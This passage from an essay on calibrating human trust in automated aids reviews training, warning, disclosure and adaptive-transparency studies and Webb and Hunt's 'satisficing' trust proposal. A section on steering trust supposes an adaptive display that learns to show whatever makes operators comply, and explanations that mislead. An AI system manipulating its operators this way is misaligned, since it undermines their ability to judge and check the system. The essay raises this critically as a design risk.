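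After the last mission, teams with calibration training agreed more strongly with the statement "I trusted the pilot" than either of the other groups. Their answers had stayed much the same since the first mission, even though they had seen the same failures as the other teams. A longer questionnaire about the pilot's ability, integrity and benevolence showed no significant difference. Coordination training, but not calibration training, helped teams overcome the pilot's failures and photograph targets faster than teams with ordinary training.

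Johnson and colleagues point out one likely reason. Only the pilot could fly the drone, so the teams had to keep working with the pilot or give up. They had no decision to make about when to rely on it, so better calibrated trust could not improve that decision. They needed to get the right information to the pilot, which they had practised in coordination training.

It is also unclear whether the training calibrated trust. The pilot performed equally badly for everyone, so the groups' different levels of trust could not all have been right, and a rating on a five-point scale doesn't show which group was closest. People whose trust holds up through repeated failures may have expected them, or may have stopped responding to evidence.

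A warning is more useful if it identifies where errors will occur and the operator can do something about them. Rieger, Schindler and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task*, told some participants about a specific weakness of an AI that helped them control a changing system. In two experiments, these participants performed better than those who had the same help without the warning, particularly when the AI was wrong. Trust in the AI after using it did not differ between the groups.

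These results fit together if the warning improved resolution. An operator who learns that the planner is bad in fog should trust it less in fog and perhaps more in clear weather, so her overall trust rating might not change. Researchers who measured only overall trust would have concluded that the warning did nothing. Wischnewski and colleagues describe a similar result with self-driving vehicles. Telling people what a vehicle could and couldn't do raised their trust in both a more capable and a less capable vehicle, and reduced accidents with the less capable one.

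Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, studied warnings for people with no expertise. They showed 418 people in the UK an AI's assessments of 15 photographs of skin lesions. Each assessment included a score for the likelihood of melanoma, a reliability score and a map of the areas that had influenced the AI. The reliability score showed how closely the image resembled those the AI had learned from. It could be very low even when the AI seemed sure of its answer, as in one case with a melanoma score of 98 and a reliability score of 11.

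Beforehand, four groups of participants saw either no examples, only confident ones, only unconfident ones, or one of each. A fifth group saw one of each and also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's answer, even though the lesion was the same. Only this fifth introduction reliably improved calibration, and only for ratings of individual cases, not for trust in the system as a whole.

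The improvement may not mean that people could tell which assessments were wrong. If their ratings were generally too high, a warning could bring them closer to the AI's real performance just by lowering all of them. Which 15 cases a person saw also explained much more of the variation than the introduction did.

Participants' calibration did not improve over the 15 cases. This is weak evidence about whether people can learn from experience, because only the researchers knew the true diagnoses, so participants could not find out when a confident answer was wrong. Participants also never had to act on an assessment, so the study can't show whether the warning would have changed their decisions.

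### Adjusting how much the system shows

Operators who already know a system's limits may not need to hear about them again, and busy ones may not have time. An adaptive display is meant to show each operator only what would help at that moment. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020) proposes a way to do this for an aid that reports whether something, such as a threat, is present. The aid can present each recommendation with low, medium or high transparency.

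The method treats the operator's trust and workload as hidden states and estimates them from whether she follows recommendations and how quickly she responds. Suppose the software thinks she is equally likely to be in a state of high or low trust. If people with high trust follow 90% of recommendations and people with low trust follow 40%, then seeing her follow one raises the chance of high trust to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.20) = 69%. Seeing her ignore one lowers it to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.30) = 14%. The estimate also takes into account what the aid recommended, whether its last recommendation was right and how much it showed. The software then chooses the level of transparency that should lead to the best result, given what it believes about her. (The technical name for such a model is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP.)

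The model assumes that behaviour related to trust and behaviour related to workload are independent once the aid's action is known. This reduces the number of parameters and makes the model easier to fit with limited data, but the assumption is doubtful because overloaded operators may turn to unreliable automation, as they did in the simulated pasteurisation plant. A model that treats compliance as trust would estimate that such an operator trusted the automation more when she actually had the least choice about using it.

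A robot can also adapt its explanations without estimating anyone's trust. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman at TU Delft studied a robot that did this in a simulated disaster area. But it adapted them based only on the time and its own earlier messages, so it could not detect whether a particular person had understood them. Verhagen's doctoral thesis, *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (2026), builds on this work and still lists adaptive agents as a topic for future research.

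The thesis also suggests that changing how the work is divided may partly substitute for a display. In one experiment, Verhagen found initial evidence that people calibrate their trust more accurately when they act jointly with the agent. This seems plausible, because someone who helps with a task sees how the agent does it as well as the result.

### Interventions and information requests

Few of these studies measured what operators asked for:

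| Intervention | Trust or beliefs | Reliance or performance | Information requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updated confidence (McGuirl and Sarter) | Estimates of the aid's accuracy | Stalls and reversed responses | None reported |
| Cues after doubtful choices (Okamura and Yamada) | Inferred from choices | Choices and accuracy | Not measured |
| Training on shortcomings (Johnson and colleagues) | Two questionnaires | Failures overcome and speed | Counted for the whole team |
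| Warning about a specific weakness (Rieger and colleagues) | Trust after use | Control of the system | None reported |
| Disclosure to lay users (Ventura and colleagues) | Ratings of each case and of the system | Not measured | Not measured |
| Adaptive transparency (*Human Trust-based Feedback Control*) | Inferred from compliance | Compliance and response time | Not part of the model |

Johnson and colleagues found that coordination training raised the ratio of information team members sent to information they requested. *Training and verbal communications in human autonomy teaming* (Johnson, Demir and colleagues), which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that teams in all three groups asked equally often, and less often as time went on. The higher ratio therefore came from people sending more. The request counts can't show whether requests fell because teams were anticipating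 each other's needs better or because they were getting complacent. The counts also include questions between the two humans, so they are a poor measure of how much people wanted to know about the pilot.

None of the interventions was designed to teach people which requests are worth making. On-demand explanations leave that choice to the operator but don't help her with it. Okamura and Yamada's rule could be adapted to do so. When the operator accepts a route in fog, the software could show a reminder that she hasn't opened the obstacle report, instead of an objection to her choice. If the report reveals half of all errors, opening it in fog is worth 15 units and takes 5, so the reminder would be useful. If it reveals only a tenth, opening it is worth 3, and the reminder would waste her time. A designer would need to know the diagnostic value of each explanation before prompting anyone to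 read it, and few researchers measure that.

### Trust that is good enough

Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, argue for aiming at sufficient trust, which they call "satisficing". They focus mainly on emergencies, such as firefighters searching a building with robots they have never used before. Such a team has no time to build an accurate picture of each robot, and how much trust it needs changes with the situation. A firefighter may trust a robot to search an empty room but not to decide whether to stop searching and help a civilian.

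The checking rule supports part of this argument. If a check costs 5 units, reveals half of all errors and saves 100 units for each error it reveals, the operator should check whenever she thinks the chance of an error is above 10%. Suppose she trusts the planner at 92% in clear weather and 82% in fog, when the true figures are 95% and 70%. Both of her estimates are wrong, but she checks in fog and not in clear weather, as she would if they were accurate.

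The operator's inaccurate estimate would matter if the stakes changed. Suppose the drones start carrying more valuable cargo and an error costs 150 units. She should now check a flight when the chance of an error is above about 6.7%. She estimates an 8% chance in clear weather, so she starts checking those flights too, although the real chance is 5% and the checks aren't worth it. Trust that is accurate enough for one job can be too inaccurate for the next, so an operator whose work varies a lot has more to gain from exact calibration.

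Webb and Hunt propose that a robot team should estimate trust throughout a mission and respond when it no longer matches what the mission needs. The team might measure trust by how closely people and robots synchronise their movements. It could then build trust, or lower it when a robot is becoming less suited to the task. It could also reduce the trust the task requires by giving people more direct control, for instance by letting a firefighter steer the robot through a difficult room. The team would agree before the mission on when to transfer control.

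The proposal is an outline and doesn't specify what trust must be sufficient for. Webb and Hunt worry that a mission could fail if trust drops too low for people and robots to cooperate. But people may need to trust the robot more than is warranted in order to cooperate. In the route planner example, "sufficient" means accurate enough to lead to the right decision, which is a stricter standard. Giving people more control avoids this problem because it doesn't require them to believe anything false about the robot.

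### The risk of steering trust

A system that deliberately raises or lowers its operator's trust may mislead her. To adjust her trust correctly, it needs an accurate estimate of its own reliability, and that estimate is most likely to be wrong when a failure has gone undetected. If the Royal Majesty had used Okamura and Yamada's rule, with the reliability of the GPS estimated from its three good years, the software would have classified an officer who navigated by the Loran-C instead as undertrusting the GPS. It would then have prompted him to go back to the GPS.

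Even an accurate system can steer operators towards the wrong goal. An adaptive display that is rewarded when operators follow recommendations will learn to show whatever makes them comply. If it is rewarded for correct decisions instead, it can learn to show evidence against a bad recommendation. Operators might find it hard to tell the two designs apart, since both vary how much they show.

Wischnewski and colleagues make a related distinction between warranted and unwarranted ways of changing trust. Telling people what a system can do is warranted. Relying on a good reputation or a humanlike appearance is unwarranted, because these can raise trust without making the system more reliable, and a designer could use them to make a poor system look better than it is. Webb and Hunt's proposal includes both kinds. They want teams to learn before a mission how a robot makes decisions and where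 it may fail, which is warranted. They also cite a study in which information given in advance changed how trustworthy, empathetic and capable people thought a chatbot was. The study shows that such "priming" affects trust, but not that it makes trust more accurate.

Explanations designed to increase trust could do harm even when the system's advice is right. *Don't be Fooled* (2024) reports an experiment in which 160 people made decisions with an AI's help. When correct advice came with incorrect explanations, people picked up flawed reasoning from the explanations, performed worse with the AI, and knew less about how to do the task afterwards. An operator who learned from such explanations would also become worse at checking the system.

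One reply is that even a display that never changes influences trust, so designers can't avoid the problem by refusing to adapt it. People can also correct some of their own false impressions. Wischnewski and colleagues describe a study in which researchers gave people wrong figures for a system's reliability, and the participants soon disregarded the figures and judged the system by the performance they observed. But people can do this only when they find out how the system performed. The participants who inspected roads and those who looked at skin lesions never learned the right answers, and many real operators learn them late or not at all.

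An assessment from outside the system would reduce the risk. Taylor's display for pilots who supervise an autonomous fighter aircraft includes an estimate of the aircraft's chance of winning in the next 30 seconds. An assessor separate from the autonomy produces the estimate from the aircraft's record in similar situations. In early trials, the estimate proved hard to compute, and Taylor thought it would probably have to combine the outside assessment with the autonomy's own. The display also depended heavily on the autonomy's suppliers for useful and reliable data.
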